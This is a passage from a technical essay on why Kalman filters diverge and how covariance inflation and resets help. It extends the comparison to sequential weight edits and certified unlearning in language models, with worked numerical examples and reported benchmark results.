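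Linearisation is another cause of divergence. The Kalman formulas require each measurement to be a linear function of the unknowns, so the extended Kalman filter replaces a curve with its tangent at the current estimate. *The Geometry of Extended Kalman Filters on Manifolds with Affine Connection* (Ge, van Goor and Mahony, 2025) traces this filter to work on estimating the orientation of the Apollo spacecraft. Suppose a sensor measures x² with noise variance 0.01, the current estimate of x is 1 with variance 1, and x is really 2. The measurement is 4, which is 3 more than predicted. The tangent at 1 has slope 2, so the filter raises its estimate by about 1.5, to about 2.5. The reported standard deviation falls to 0.05, while the actual error is about 0.5.

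Weather forecasters also work with small samples. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017) puts their problem at around a billion unknowns and ten million observations. A covariance matrix for a billion unknowns has 10¹⁸ entries, so the ensemble Kalman filter instead estimates the covariance from the spread of a modest number of forecasts run side by side.

That calculation is biased. In *Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures*, Raanes, Bocquet and Carrassi (2019) trace the bias to the curved relation between the variance before an update and the variance after it. Suppose the true variance before an update and R are both 1, so the variance afterwards should be 0.5. If half the samples put the first variance at 0.5 and half at 1.5, their average is correct, but the variances after the update are 0.33 and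 0.6, which average 0.47. In a test with 40 forecasts and one unknown, Raanes and colleagues found a long-run average of 0.98 where the true value was 1.

A 2% bias is harmless by itself, and Raanes and colleagues reject the common idea that it accumulates until the reported variance reaches zero. A variance that is too small gives a smaller gain, which then reduces the variance by less. The bias becomes dangerous in chaotic systems such as the atmosphere, where an ensemble's spread, if too small, can also grow too slowly between measurements, making the next reported variance even less adequate.

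Rounding can stop a filter from updating its estimate. Suppose the estimate's variance P is 1,000,000, the measurement noise variance R is 0.001, and the computer keeps six digits. The gain K should be 0.999999999 but is rounded to 1, so the new variance, (1 − K)P, becomes 0 instead of 0.001. Every later gain is then 0/(0 + R) = 0, and no measurement can change the estimate again. With several unknowns, rounding can also produce negative variances. Many designers therefore store a square root of the covariance, whose values span a smaller range. *Numerical Aspects of Different Kalman Filter Implementations* (Verhaegen and Van Dooren, 1986) analyses how rounding errors spread through the conventional filter and three square-root versions.

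### Catastrophic divergence

The running mean gets further from the truth, but it always stays within the range of its readings. Some filters fail much more severely. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (Tong, Majda and Kelly, 2015) discusses catastrophic divergence, in which the estimates grow toward the largest numbers the computer can hold while the true state stays within ordinary limits.

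The update itself plays a crucial part in this, so an unstable forecasting program is not a sufficient explanation. Suppose a filter has two unknowns and measures only one. It corrects the unmeasured one through the covariance between them, which it calculates from the ensemble. If the ensemble gives a variance of 1 for the measured unknown and a covariance of 4, and R is 1, each unit of innovation moves the unmeasured unknown by 4/(1 + 1) = 2 units. If the real covariance is close to zero, this correction turns a small error into a larger one. The next forecast can pass that error back to the measured unknown, producing a larger innovation and an even larger wrong correction.

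This is like having a > 1 in the recursion for D. It can't happen in the running mean, where 1 − K is never above 1. The difference affects the choice of remedy, since a larger gain helps the running mean catch up but can make a wrong correction worse.

### Inflation and fading memory

Covariance inflation deliberately enlarges the reported uncertainty so that new data keep their influence. There are two simple versions, one multiplying the variance before each update and the other adding to it:

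P → αP, with α above 1 (multiplicative)

P → P + q, with q above 0 (additive)

With several unknowns, additive inflation adds q to every entry on the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

In the example, α = 1.111 keeps the gain at 0.1. Once the filter has settled, inflation raises the variance from 0.1 to 0.111, the next gain is 0.111/(0.111 + 1) = 0.1, and the update brings the variance back to 0.1. Adding q = 0.0111 at each step has the same effect. The estimate's average lag behind the truth then satisfies lag = 0.9 × (lag + 0.1), so it levels off at 0.9.

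A constant gain K also makes the estimate noisier. Noise in the readings gives the estimate a variance of K/(2 − K), which is 0.053 for a gain of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the running mean after 100 steps. The table shows the trade-off between lag and noise. The mean squared error is the square of the lag plus the noise variance.

| Gain | Inflation α | Lag | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
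|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k, at step 100 | 1 | 4.95 | 0.01 | 24.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.86 |
| 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.163 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.34 |

A gain of about 0.28 is best here, but finding it requires knowing how fast x rises. If x were constant, these inflated filters would all do worse in the long run than the running mean.

Luo and Hoteit (2013), in *Covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter*, derive limits on inflation from the residual, the gap between the estimate and the measurement after an update. With too little inflation the residual stays too large, and with too much the estimate fits the noise. For one unknown, the residual is the innovation multiplied by R/(αP + R). In the example, P had become so small by step 100 that a designer who had used no inflation until then would need a single inflation by a factor of between about 150 and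 900 to cut the innovation of 5 to a residual between 0.5 and 2.

A fading-memory estimate is a weighted average in which a reading that is j steps old has weight wʲ, with w below 1. Anderson and Moore show that this is equivalent to inflating the variance at every step. In the example, w = 1/α = 0.9. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the newest reading counts for a tenth of the total, the same as a gain of 0.1.

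A designer can also keep only a fixed number of recent readings. The average of the latest 19 has the same lag and noise variance as the filter with a gain of 0.1, but the computer has to store all 19. Anderson and Moore consider exponential weighting more straightforward, though they suspect that a fixed window may be more powerful because it removes old data completely. They also mention the cruder option of setting a minimum gain and using it whenever the calculated gain falls below it.

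Inflation doesn't necessarily make the filter's reported uncertainty accurate. With a gain of 0.1, the reported standard deviation is 0.32, but the typical error is 0.93. Anderson and Moore state that, for random errors, the real variance is never larger than the reported one if the designer overstates the noise and the initial uncertainty and the rest of the model is right. This guarantee doesn't cover a steady rise, which is a bias rather than noise.

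Correcting the filter's model works better still. If the filter also estimated the rate of rise, it would have no lag at step 100, and its error variance would be 0.039, about a sixth of the best result in the table. Raanes and colleagues likewise advise designers to use whatever they know about the errors before turning to multiplicative inflation.

Constant inflation also applies when nothing is wrong, and Tong and colleagues note that it still leaves filters open to catastrophic divergence. Their adaptive version switches on only when a test detects a malfunction. It adds to the variance the amount

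c × Θ × (1 + Ξ), if Θ > M₁ or Ξ > M₂, and otherwise 0

Here Θ is the typical size of the innovations across the ensemble, and Ξ is the size of the covariance between the measured and unmeasured state variables. The designer chooses the constant c and the thresholds M₁ and M₂.

With only one unknown, Ξ is zero. Suppose c is 1, M₁ is 2.5, and Θ is the size of the innovation. Without noise, the running mean's innovation first exceeds the threshold at step 51, when it reaches 2.55. The rule raises the variance from 0.02 to 2.57 and the gain from 0.02 to 0.72, so the estimate closes most of the gap in one step.

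Tong and colleagues prove that their adaptive filter's estimates stay bounded if the system it tracks steadily loses energy, as many physical systems do. In their simulations, the filter was at least as accurate as the standard ones and never diverged catastrophically. But its test can't detect errors that leave both Θ and Ξ small, such as a constant sensor bias.

### Covariance resets and fresh fixes

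Engineers use "reset" for two different operations. A covariance reset keeps the estimate but restores a large uncertainty, so that later measurements can move the estimate again. Re-initialising on a fresh fix also replaces the estimate with a new measurement from a trusted source. Some papers on the extended Kalman filter, including one by Ge and colleagues, also have a "reset step", which only moves the linearisation to the latest estimate.

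If the engineer resets P from 0.01 to 1 at step 100 of the example, the estimate stays at 5.05, which is 4.95 too low. The next gain is 1/2, and after ten more readings the mean error is 0.95, compared with 5.45 without the reset. If a ground station instead supplied a fix with variance 0.04, the mean error would drop to zero immediately.

Neither operation corrects the assumption that x is constant. A hundred steps later, the error is back to 5.05 after the covariance reset and is 5.96 after the fresh fix. It is larger after the fresh fix because the accurate fix left the filter with a small variance and therefore a small gain.

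The Apollo filters needed covariance resets in flight. Savely and colleagues describe the major problem in this part of navigation as saturation of the covariance matrix, which held the filter's uncertainties. The matrix allowed reasonable corrections at first but soon reduced them until no useful correction was possible. Engineers worked around this by repeatedly resetting the matrix at times chosen through extensive analysis before the mission. The schedule could have been less effective if the flight had departed from the plan.

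The engineers also considered a more selective reset. Rolling the lunar module by 180 degrees between two early sets of sightings gave good estimates of the radar's angle errors, but the filter's uncertainty about those errors then became too small for it to absorb later mistakes in the other craft's position. Restoring the uncertainty while keeping the angle estimates would have worked in theory, but the radar's angle errors were so small that the engineers decided it wasn't worth doing.

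A stored reference can limit drift without replacing the whole estimate. Francesch Huc and D'Amico (2026), in *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter*, track an unfamiliar spacecraft with a single camera. A network estimates how the view has changed between consecutive images. Adding up these changes, known as dead reckoning, is prone to divergence because each small error stays in the total, so their filter also compares the current image with selected older images it has stored. In simulated approaches to 11 spacecraft that the network hadn't seen in training, the median orientation error was 3.7 degrees.

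### How far the comparison with patched models goes

Filters and patched models share the basic recursion, so the terms can be matched up.

| Filter | Patched model |
|---|---|
| Hidden quantity | The behaviour of a clean retrain |
| Estimate | The current weights |
| Measurement | A request or an observed fault, with a few examples |
| Gain | How strongly the patch fits those examples at the expense of what the weights already hold |
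| Innovation | The difference between an expected and an actual test result |
| Covariance | Usually nothing |
| Re-initialising on a fresh fix | A clean retrain |

A clean retrain resembles a fresh fix because it discards the patched weights and whatever errors they contain. A covariance reset would correspond to keeping the weights but letting later patches change them more freely, for instance by removing a penalty on large changes. The existing errors would remain until a later patch happened to correct them.

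Unlike a position fix, a retrain uses mostly the same data as before, so it is more like running the filter again over all the stored readings. In the example, that would produce the same running mean and the same error of 4.95, because the recursion was already equivalent to a batch calculation and the whole error came from assuming that x was constant. A retrain removes errors that built up from patch to patch, but it can't remove a fault in the data or training method it inherits. If the developer keeps patching in the same way afterwards, drift starts again, as it did after the ground station's fix.

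The missing covariance is a more serious difference. A patched model consists of weights, with no record of how uncertain each one is. A full covariance for a model with eight billion weights would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Strictly speaking, a model with no estimate of its own error can drift but cannot show filter divergence, because there is nothing to compare the real error with.

A developer can still use a version of the innovation test by measuring how much test scores normally vary. Suppose scores on questions that no patch should affect vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and each patch lowers the true score by 0.1 points. Comparing each model with the one just before it, as the company that tests only one change at a time does, would not reveal this loss, because it is a fifth of the normal variation. Comparing the model after 25 patches with an accurately measured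 score for the original would show a loss of 2.5 points, or five standard deviations, and the squared ratio is 25, as in the running mean. Comparison with the original would still miss a fault that the test questions don't cover, just as the innovation test misses a sensor bias.

The usual fault in a patched model may also be the opposite of the running mean's, where the gain was too small and old data crowded out new. A model edit typically fits its one prompt closely and may disturb much of what the model learned before. This is closer to the bottom row of the inflation table, where the estimate follows the latest reading too closely, and giving new data even more weight would make it worse. A method that strictly protected every earlier edit could have the opposite fault, with less and less room for new edits, and inflation might help in that case. A developer would need to know which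 fault a method has before copying a remedy from navigation.

Patches also provide very little information about the deployed model's state. Weather forecasters have roughly one observation for every hundred unknowns, and Carrassi and colleagues explain that the physical model compensates by carrying information from observed places to unobserved ones. An edit may be based on a single prompt, in a model with eight billion weights. Developers have no equations as reliable for inferring from one wrong answer which other answers an earlier patch has damaged.

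Inflation cannot supply information that a filter lacks. Suppose a filter has two unknowns and gives them variances of 4 and 0, with no covariance between them. Multiplying the variances by 10 gives 40 and 0, so the second unknown still has a gain of zero, however wrong its estimate is. Luo and Hoteit make the same point about ensembles that are too small, and Raanes and colleagues conclude that inflation is futile when an ensemble has too few members to cover all the directions in which errors grow. Additive inflation would give the second unknown a positive variance, but its estimate would not change unless a measurement carried information about it. Similarly, letting a patched model's weights move more freely won't restore an ability that earlier patches damaged unless the developer also has training examples of that ability or a copy of the weights from before the damage.

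## Sequential edits to model weights

Model edits resemble Kalman updates more closely than other patches do, because a formula determines each change. Researchers can therefore derive how a long series of edits will change the weights, then test the prediction on real models.

### How locate-then-edit works

Every block of a language model includes a feed-forward layer with two main matrices. The first produces the key, and the second is the lookup table that locate-then-edit methods change. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that the editing program first locates the layers that most influence a fact, usually a few early ones.

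For the prompt "The president of the United States is", the key k comes from "States", the last token of the subject. Gradient descent finds the target value v, and the edit must then add the residual r = v − W₀k to the original output W₀k, where W₀ is the original matrix.

The program also needs keys for knowledge that the edit should leave alone, which form the columns of a matrix K₀. It looks for the change Δ that minimises

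Σ ‖(W₀ + Δ)kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

The sum measures how far the new facts are from their target values, and the last term measures how much the protected values have moved. Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact answer:

Δ = BA⁻¹, where B = Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ and A = λK₀K₀ᵀ + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

B writes each residual at its key, and A⁻¹ shrinks the change in directions that many keys share. For example, if the matrix is a single number, the key is 1 and the protected keys contribute 1 to A, then one edit gives Δ = r/2, which moves the value halfway from the old one to the new one.

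The best-known methods differ mainly in how they strike this balance. ROME (2022) writes one fact and requires the new value exactly. MEMIT (2023) writes many facts together and compromises between the two goals, with λ set to 15,000 by default. AlphaEdit (2025) allows changes only in directions that the protected keys don't use, so ΔK₀ is zero. Liu and colleagues show that the formula becomes ROME's if the new facts get infinite weight, and closely resembles AlphaEdit's if the protected keys get infinite weight.

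### Three ways to add the next edit

The formula can handle any number of edits at once, but a company's requests arrive one at a time. When a developer simply applies MEMIT again for each request, edit t adds

rₜkₜᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + kₜkₜᵀ)⁻¹

as if no other edit existed. Newer methods protect the keys of earlier edits as well as K₀. They add rₜkₜᵀAₜ⁻¹, where Aₜ includes every key so far.

Liu and colleagues derive a batch-equivalent update from the same formula. Since Δ = BA⁻¹, B always equals ΔA. A new edit adds rₜkₜᵀ to B and kₜkₜᵀ to A, so

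Bₜ = Δₜ₋₁Aₜ₋₁ + rₜkₜᵀ

Bₜ = Δₜ₋₁(Aₜ − kₜkₜᵀ) + rₜkₜᵀ

Bₜ = Δₜ₋₁Aₜ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Multiplying by Aₜ⁻¹ gives the update:

Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

The extra term Δₜ₋₁kₜ is the change that earlier edits have already made to the output at the new key. Subtracting it leaves the target value minus the matrix's current output, which is the part of the requested change still to be made. This difference corresponds to the innovation in a Kalman filter, and kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹ corresponds to the gain.

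An editing method that measures the residual against the current weights makes the same subtraction automatically, provided the target value stays fixed. The changes still accumulate if the method also searches for a new target from the current model and each search ends a distance r beyond the current output.

Liu and colleagues work through an example in which the weight matrix is a single number. The protected keys contribute 1 to A, every key is 1, and every edit has the same residual r, measured against the original weight. Edit t adds r/2 if the method ignores earlier edits and r/(t + 1) if it protects their keys. Making all t edits in one batch would add r × t/(t + 1) in total.

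| Edits | Ignores earlier edits | Protects earlier keys | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50r | 0.50r | 0.50r |
| 2 | 1.00r | 0.83r | 0.67r |
| 10 | 5.0r | 2.0r | 0.91r |
| 100 | 50r | 4.2r | 0.99r |

All 100 edits are meant to make the same change, so the total should be close to r. Protecting earlier keys makes each later edit smaller, but the method keeps adding a change that is already present, and the total ends at about four times the right value. Real edits have different keys and overlap less. If the keys were all at right angles to each other and the protected keys were spread evenly across all directions, the three methods would give the same result.

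The upper bounds on growth follow the same pattern for full matrices. Here, the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Method | Most that the size can grow in t edits |
|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | t × Cᵣ/(2√m) |
| Protects earlier keys | (1 + ln t) × CᵣCₖ/α |
| Batch-equivalent | CᵣCₖ/α |

Cᵣ and Cₖ are the maximum lengths of a residual and a key, m is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ (the protection in its weakest direction), and α is the least average strength of the keys in any direction. A method that ignores earlier edits can add the same amount with every edit, so its bound is linear. Protecting earlier keys limits edit t to an amount proportional to 1/t, so the bound grows logarithmically, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. The batch formula divides t residuals by a quantity that also grows with t, so its bound is constant.

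The logarithmic and constant bounds require the edit keys to spread over every input direction. The edited matrices in Llama 3 8B take 14,336-dimensional inputs, and 10,000 keys cannot cover that many directions. Strictly, then, these two bounds apply only to runs longer than the 10,000 edits in the experiments.

All three bounds also assume that residuals and keys stay below a fixed length. Liu and colleagues point out that both can grow with the weights as a model nears collapse. Each edit then makes the next one larger, as when a is above 1 in the recursion for D. This may explain why *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* found exponential rather than linear growth.

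### What 10,000 edits did to four models

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The edits came from two standard datasets, CounterFact (deliberately false facts) and ZsRE (factual questions).

Methods that ignored earlier edits typically failed after a few hundred edits, while those that protected earlier keys lasted for thousands. With that version of MEMIT, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, just as edit success and the model's accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply. Some developers instead trim each edit after computing it, for example by deleting its smallest entries. Four such methods delayed failure by only a few hundred edits, which fits the theory, because trimming doesn't change how fast the bound grows.

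Batch-equivalent MEMIT lasted through all 10,000 edits. These are its scores on Qwen3 8B with CounterFact, in percent:

| Test | After 1,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| Other wordings of them | 54.4 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| Unrelated prompts (locality) | 11.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 83.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 |
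| Inference between sentences (NLI) | 83.5 | 83.0 | 80.5 |

The weights grew slowly. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the size of the edited matrix rose from 170 to 212 in layer 4, but only from 181 to 189 in layer 6.

The locality scores are low, but editing probably did not cause most of the shortfall. On Llama 3, batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8%, and methods that leave the weights untouched scored at most 21.6%. Presumably the test counts only one particular answer as correct, and even the unedited model seldom ranks that answer first. The decline on Qwen3 is more worrying. Locality fell by more than a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits while scores on the general tests hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the general tests would have missed the decline.

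### Rounding errors in the recursion

The batch-equivalent update is exact on paper, but computers round. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing it in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on Qwen3 8B. The fully recursive version calculates both the inverse A⁻¹ and the weights from their previous values. Another version computes a fresh inverse each time but still adds each change to the previous weights. The last keeps running totals of A and B, computes Δ from them, and adds it to the original weights. The table shows success on the edited prompts, in percent:

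| Method | CounterFact, 2,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 97.6 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Fully recursive | 95.3 | 81.2 | 83.9 |
| Fresh inverse | 96.9 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Rebuilt from the original weights | 97.6 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the fully recursive version had lost 10.1 points to rounding. Recomputing the inverse recovered 7 of them, and rebuilding from the original weights recovered the rest. The batch result also fell, from 97.6% at 2,000 edits to 91.3% at 10,000. One would expect this decline when more facts have to share the same matrices, and rounding can't explain it.

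The fully recursive version completed 10,000 edits to Llama 3 in about nine hours, compared with 15 to 28 hours for the older methods. Most of the time saved comes from avoiding matrix inversions, which take about three seconds per edit. For a company that makes 500 edits a year, inversions would take 25 minutes a year, so it has little reason to accept the rounding errors. The company does need to keep the original weights, which take up about 0.2 gigabytes for each edited matrix in Llama 3.

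### Soft constraints in RLSEdit

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, use nearly the same recursion, with an extra penalty on distance from the original weights. Their method, RLSEdit, minimises

Σ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + p²‖W − W₀‖² + q²‖(W − W₀)K₀‖²

The developer chooses p and q. ROME treats each new fact as a hard constraint, and AlphaEdit does the same for protected knowledge, whereas RLSEdit can relax either constraint slightly. Its update is recursive least squares, the form a Kalman filter takes when the hidden quantity is constant.

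Wang and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the edited matrix can move after T edits:

‖W_T − W₀‖ ≤ (1/p²) × ‖Σ rₜkₜᵀ‖

‖(W_T − W₀)K₀‖ ≤ (1/q) × Σ ‖eₜ‖

Here eₜ is the gap between the target and the current output just before edit t. A larger p or q tightens the corresponding bound, but both sums can grow with the number of edits, so the bounds don't show that drift levels off. In the one-number example, with p = 1 and q = 0, the bound on the weights allows a movement of 100r after 100 edits, while the actual movement is 0.99r.

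Over a very long run of edits, the weights converge to a fixed matrix if the average statistics of the edits stabilize. But if p and q are constant, the penalties become negligible relative to the growing sum of edits, so this matrix is the best fit to the edits alone and does not depend on the original weights. To keep the influence of the original weights constant, the developer would have to raise p² and q² in proportion to the number of edits. The batch formula has the same weakness if λ stays fixed.

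Wang and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits in groups of 100. On Llama 3 8B, RLSEdit's success score was 89.9%, against 66.8% for AlphaEdit and 49.7% for MEMIT. This score usually measures only how often the new answer is more probable than the old one, so even a broken model can get about 50%. On Qwen2.5 7B, RLSEdit scored 94.5% and AlphaEdit 94.1%, and AlphaEdit did slightly better on reworded prompts and on related facts that should not change.

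After all 10,000 edits to Llama 3, RLSEdit scored 71.2% on the first 500 and 81.3% on the first 4,000, the best of the methods tested. Its objective weights every edit equally, so the lower score on the first 500 suggests that something outside the objective was changing. The keys may have shifted, because the program computed them on an earlier version of the model.

Equal weighting is also a problem when a later edit replaces an earlier one. If a country changes its prime minister twice, the two edit requests have nearly the same key but different target values. If the protected keys hardly use the direction of that key, the least-squares solution is close to the average of the two values, which may not produce either name. The developer could avoid this by subtracting the old request's contribution from A and B before adding the new one. Gradually reducing the weight of all old edits,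 as a fading-memory filter does, would also weaken edits that are still correct.

### Why edited models collapse

Growth in the size of the weights may not fully explain why edited models collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that 2,000 MEMIT edits turned a matrix's strongest singular directions almost at right angles to the originals. They also tested whether the direction of a change matters separately from its size, by adding random changes of equal size to different groups of directions in Llama 3. Changes to the directions holding the top 20% of the matrix's total strength sharply lowered scores on general language tasks, while changes to those holding the bottom 30% had almost no effect.

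The proposed remedy, REVIVE, splits each edit into parts along the original matrix's singular directions and removes every part that involves a dominant direction. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, MEMIT's success rate was 0.08% alone and 83% with REVIVE. But REVIVE also limits growth. In one GPT-J matrix, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but only to 163 with it. We therefore can't tell from REVIVE's success whether rotation or growth did the damage. The test with equal-sized changes is better evidence that direction matters.

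Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, focus instead on the weakest directions in a layer's activations, the vectors it produces as it processes text. They divide the change along each direction by the typical size of the activations along it. If an edit causes a change of 0.001 along each of two directions, and the activations are typically around 10 along one and 0.0001 along the other, the relative changes are 0.01% and 1,000%. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction was more than 100 million times as strong as the weakest.

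If every edit pushes a weak direction the same way, the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues found that larger relative changes went with lower success on edited facts, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. For AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Relative change and damage both tend to rise as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

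The two accounts are compatible, since one describes directions in the weight matrix and the other describes directions in the activations. Ren and colleagues also don't assume that the weak directions carry anything useful, and a large relative change in a direction that later layers ignore would do no harm. The evidence for the strong directions is better, because Zhang and colleagues changed them deliberately and measured the effect on performance.

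*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to stop growth completely. Instead of adding a change to the matrix W, the editing program multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, the squared size of RW is

tr(WᵀRᵀRW) = tr(WᵀW)

which is the squared size of W. The condition number, the ratio of the strongest singular value to the weakest, also stays the same. Xu and colleagues report 12% better performance in sequential editing than existing methods, with the model keeping about 96% of its general abilities.

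Although a 200-fold increase in the norm is a clear warning, a stable norm is weak evidence that a model is sound. If R rotated every output by 90 degrees, the norm and condition number of W would not change, but the outputs would be at right angles to the originals. The method avoids this by choosing an R that also keeps the protected outputs close to their old values.

### Lifelong normalisation

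Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied a family of methods that lasts much longer. For each edit, these methods compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, rather than searching for a target value. They then subtract the running mean of all gradients so far and divide by their running standard deviation, a step Ma and colleagues call lifelong normalisation. Finally, they turn the result into a weight change by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large changes.

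Subtracting the mean removes any push that all the edits share. Suppose one component of the gradient has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Two edits with values of 0.9 and 0.7 would push the weights in the same direction, but normalisation turns the values into 1 and −1, which push in opposite directions. In the recursion for D, this removes a systematic error and leaves errors that can partly cancel. Ma and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the average squared size of an update stays bounded and that updates for unrelated edits become nearly perpendicular.

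One assumption is that changes in the true mean of the gradients shrink faster than 1/t. Otherwise the running mean can lag behind the true mean, as in the diverging filter that averaged all its readings. Ma and colleagues checked this assumption by confirming that their running estimates changed less over time. This is weak support, because a running mean typically changes less over time even when the quantity being averaged keeps taking random steps of the same size.

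Ma and colleagues' experiments are more convincing. They ran the second half of a long series of edits with and without the first half, and the later edits succeeded more often when the earlier ones had come first. The earlier edits had probably improved the program's estimates of the mean and standard deviation. Ma and colleagues used this in a method called StableEdit, which starts with a few warm-up edits. Replacing these with unrelated medical edits changed the scores by only 0.43 points on average, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend much on what the warm-up edits contain.

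StableEdit still had a 72% success rate on Llama 3 after 500,000 edits, compared with 25% for the unedited model, and some runs reached two million edits. In a shorter test of up to 30,000 edits, scores on general language tasks largely held up with the methods that use lifelong normalisation, but fell rapidly with the other methods.

Ma and colleagues also removed the normalisation from StableEdit. After about 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B, success fell from 78.9% to 39.13%, which they describe as a collapse. The unedited model scored 39.14%, and scores on unrelated facts were also back at their unedited level, so the edits had failed but the model was undamaged. This test shows that StableEdit needs normalisation to make its edits large enough, but doesn't show that normalisation protects a model from damage.

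### Code, events and reasoning

Most of these experiments test short factual answers. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) instead used edits that change a programming function, for example by renaming it or adding a required input. They tested seven editing methods on three code models, with 2,040 problems and 140 invented changes, and ran the programs the edited models wrote.

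Before editing, every model scored 1.00 on the test problems, counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. After a single edit, scores fell to between 0.23 and 0.69 on new problems that needed the changed function. On problems that didn't involve that function, models edited with MEMIT scored between 0.28 and 0.81, while those edited with GRACE, which stores its corrections outside the weights, scored between 0.83 and 0.93.

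A model could pass a test even when the edit had not worked. On a subset of problems where CodeLlama had used the function before editing, the fine-tuned model solved 40%, using the new version of the function in 17% and working around it in 23%. When Chhetri and colleagues applied edits one after another, scores for most combinations of method and model fell to nearly zero, even on unrelated problems, mainly because the programs no longer compiled. Code is a strict test because one wrong token can stop a program from running, but a company whose assistant writes code needs its programs to run after each edit.

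Ren and colleagues let the edited models write whole answers and had another model judge them by meaning. On a dataset of events, each involving several linked facts, most weight-editing methods did poorly after a single edit and failed almost completely after a series of edits. The researchers also edited a model trained to reason step by step. Ten edits with ROME lowered its average accuracy in mathematics by 2.7 points, and 100 edits reduced it to almost zero, while AlphaEdit had little effect. Sometimes the edited model began with the new answer and then reasoned back to the old one.

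SCR, a simple method that retrieves relevant text from a store and adds it to the prompt, beat every weight editor in these comparisons. After a series of ZsRE edits, the reasoning model's average score was 60 with SCR and 24 with AlphaEdit. SCR makes each answer slower, but it does not change the weights, so it cannot make them drift. To update a fact such as who is prime minister, a company would do better to try retrieval first.

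### Where batch-equivalence stops

The proof of batch-equivalence requires every key and residual to stay fixed. They do if the developer edits only one layer, or treats several layers as separate problems and computes their keys and residuals from the original weights. In the standard multi-layer version of MEMIT, however, an edit to layer 4 changes the input to layer 5, and therefore layer 5's keys and residuals. The totals A and B for layer 5 then contain keys that the model no longer produces.

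Liu and colleagues compared two sources of target values on Qwen3 8B after 10,000 edits. Values from the original model gave success rates of 89.7% on CounterFact and 88.8% on ZsRE, compared with 92.1% and 91.3% for the true batch. Values from the current model raised the rates to 93.8% and 98.3%. The sequential method then no longer matched the batch but outperformed it, so the batch result isn't the best that editing can achieve.

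A model that exactly matches the batch result still does not match a clean retrain, because the batch formula fits only the keys and values in the requests. A model retrained on text from after a change of government would also have been trained on information about the new cabinet and what the former prime minister did next. Nothing in the least-squares objective moves the edited model's answers on those subjects towards the retrained model's.

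Tests with related questions gave similar results. Ren and colleagues found that after a series of ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer for 69% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions that required reasoning from them. As in Jung and colleagues' tests, the difficulty of such questions probably explains part of the gap. The experiments in this section compare edited models with the original model, the batch result or a list of correct answers, so they don't measure how far the edited models are from a clean retrain.

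## Sequential unlearning with a provable error bound

For some simple models, a developer can prove how close a patched model is to a clean retrain without doing the retraining. The proofs come from research on unlearning and rely on adding random noise to the model, so that any remaining trace of the deleted data is too faint to detect. Such a proof gives a certificate, a bound on how well anyone could tell the patched model apart from a stated reference model.

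### Indistinguishability and added noise

With added noise, unlearning and retraining both give a different model each time, so each has a probability distribution over possible models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare the two distributions. For every set S of possible models, they require

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

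and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If both hold, the models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. A small ε means that no outcome is much more likely under one procedure than under the other, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

Suppose ε is 0.5, δ is 0.0001, and an attacker has a test that flags 10% of retrained models as containing a certain record. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, the test will flag between 6.1% and 16.5% of unlearned models. A flag is therefore weak evidence that the record was ever in the training data.

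Similar weights alone don't give this protection. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one feature occurs in only one training example. Retraining without that example gives the feature a weight of exactly zero. If the unlearned model gives it a weight of 0.001, that tiny difference reveals that the example was in the original training data.

Noise hides the difference. If two models are at most a distance Δ apart, it is enough to add to every weight random noise with standard deviation

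σ = (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

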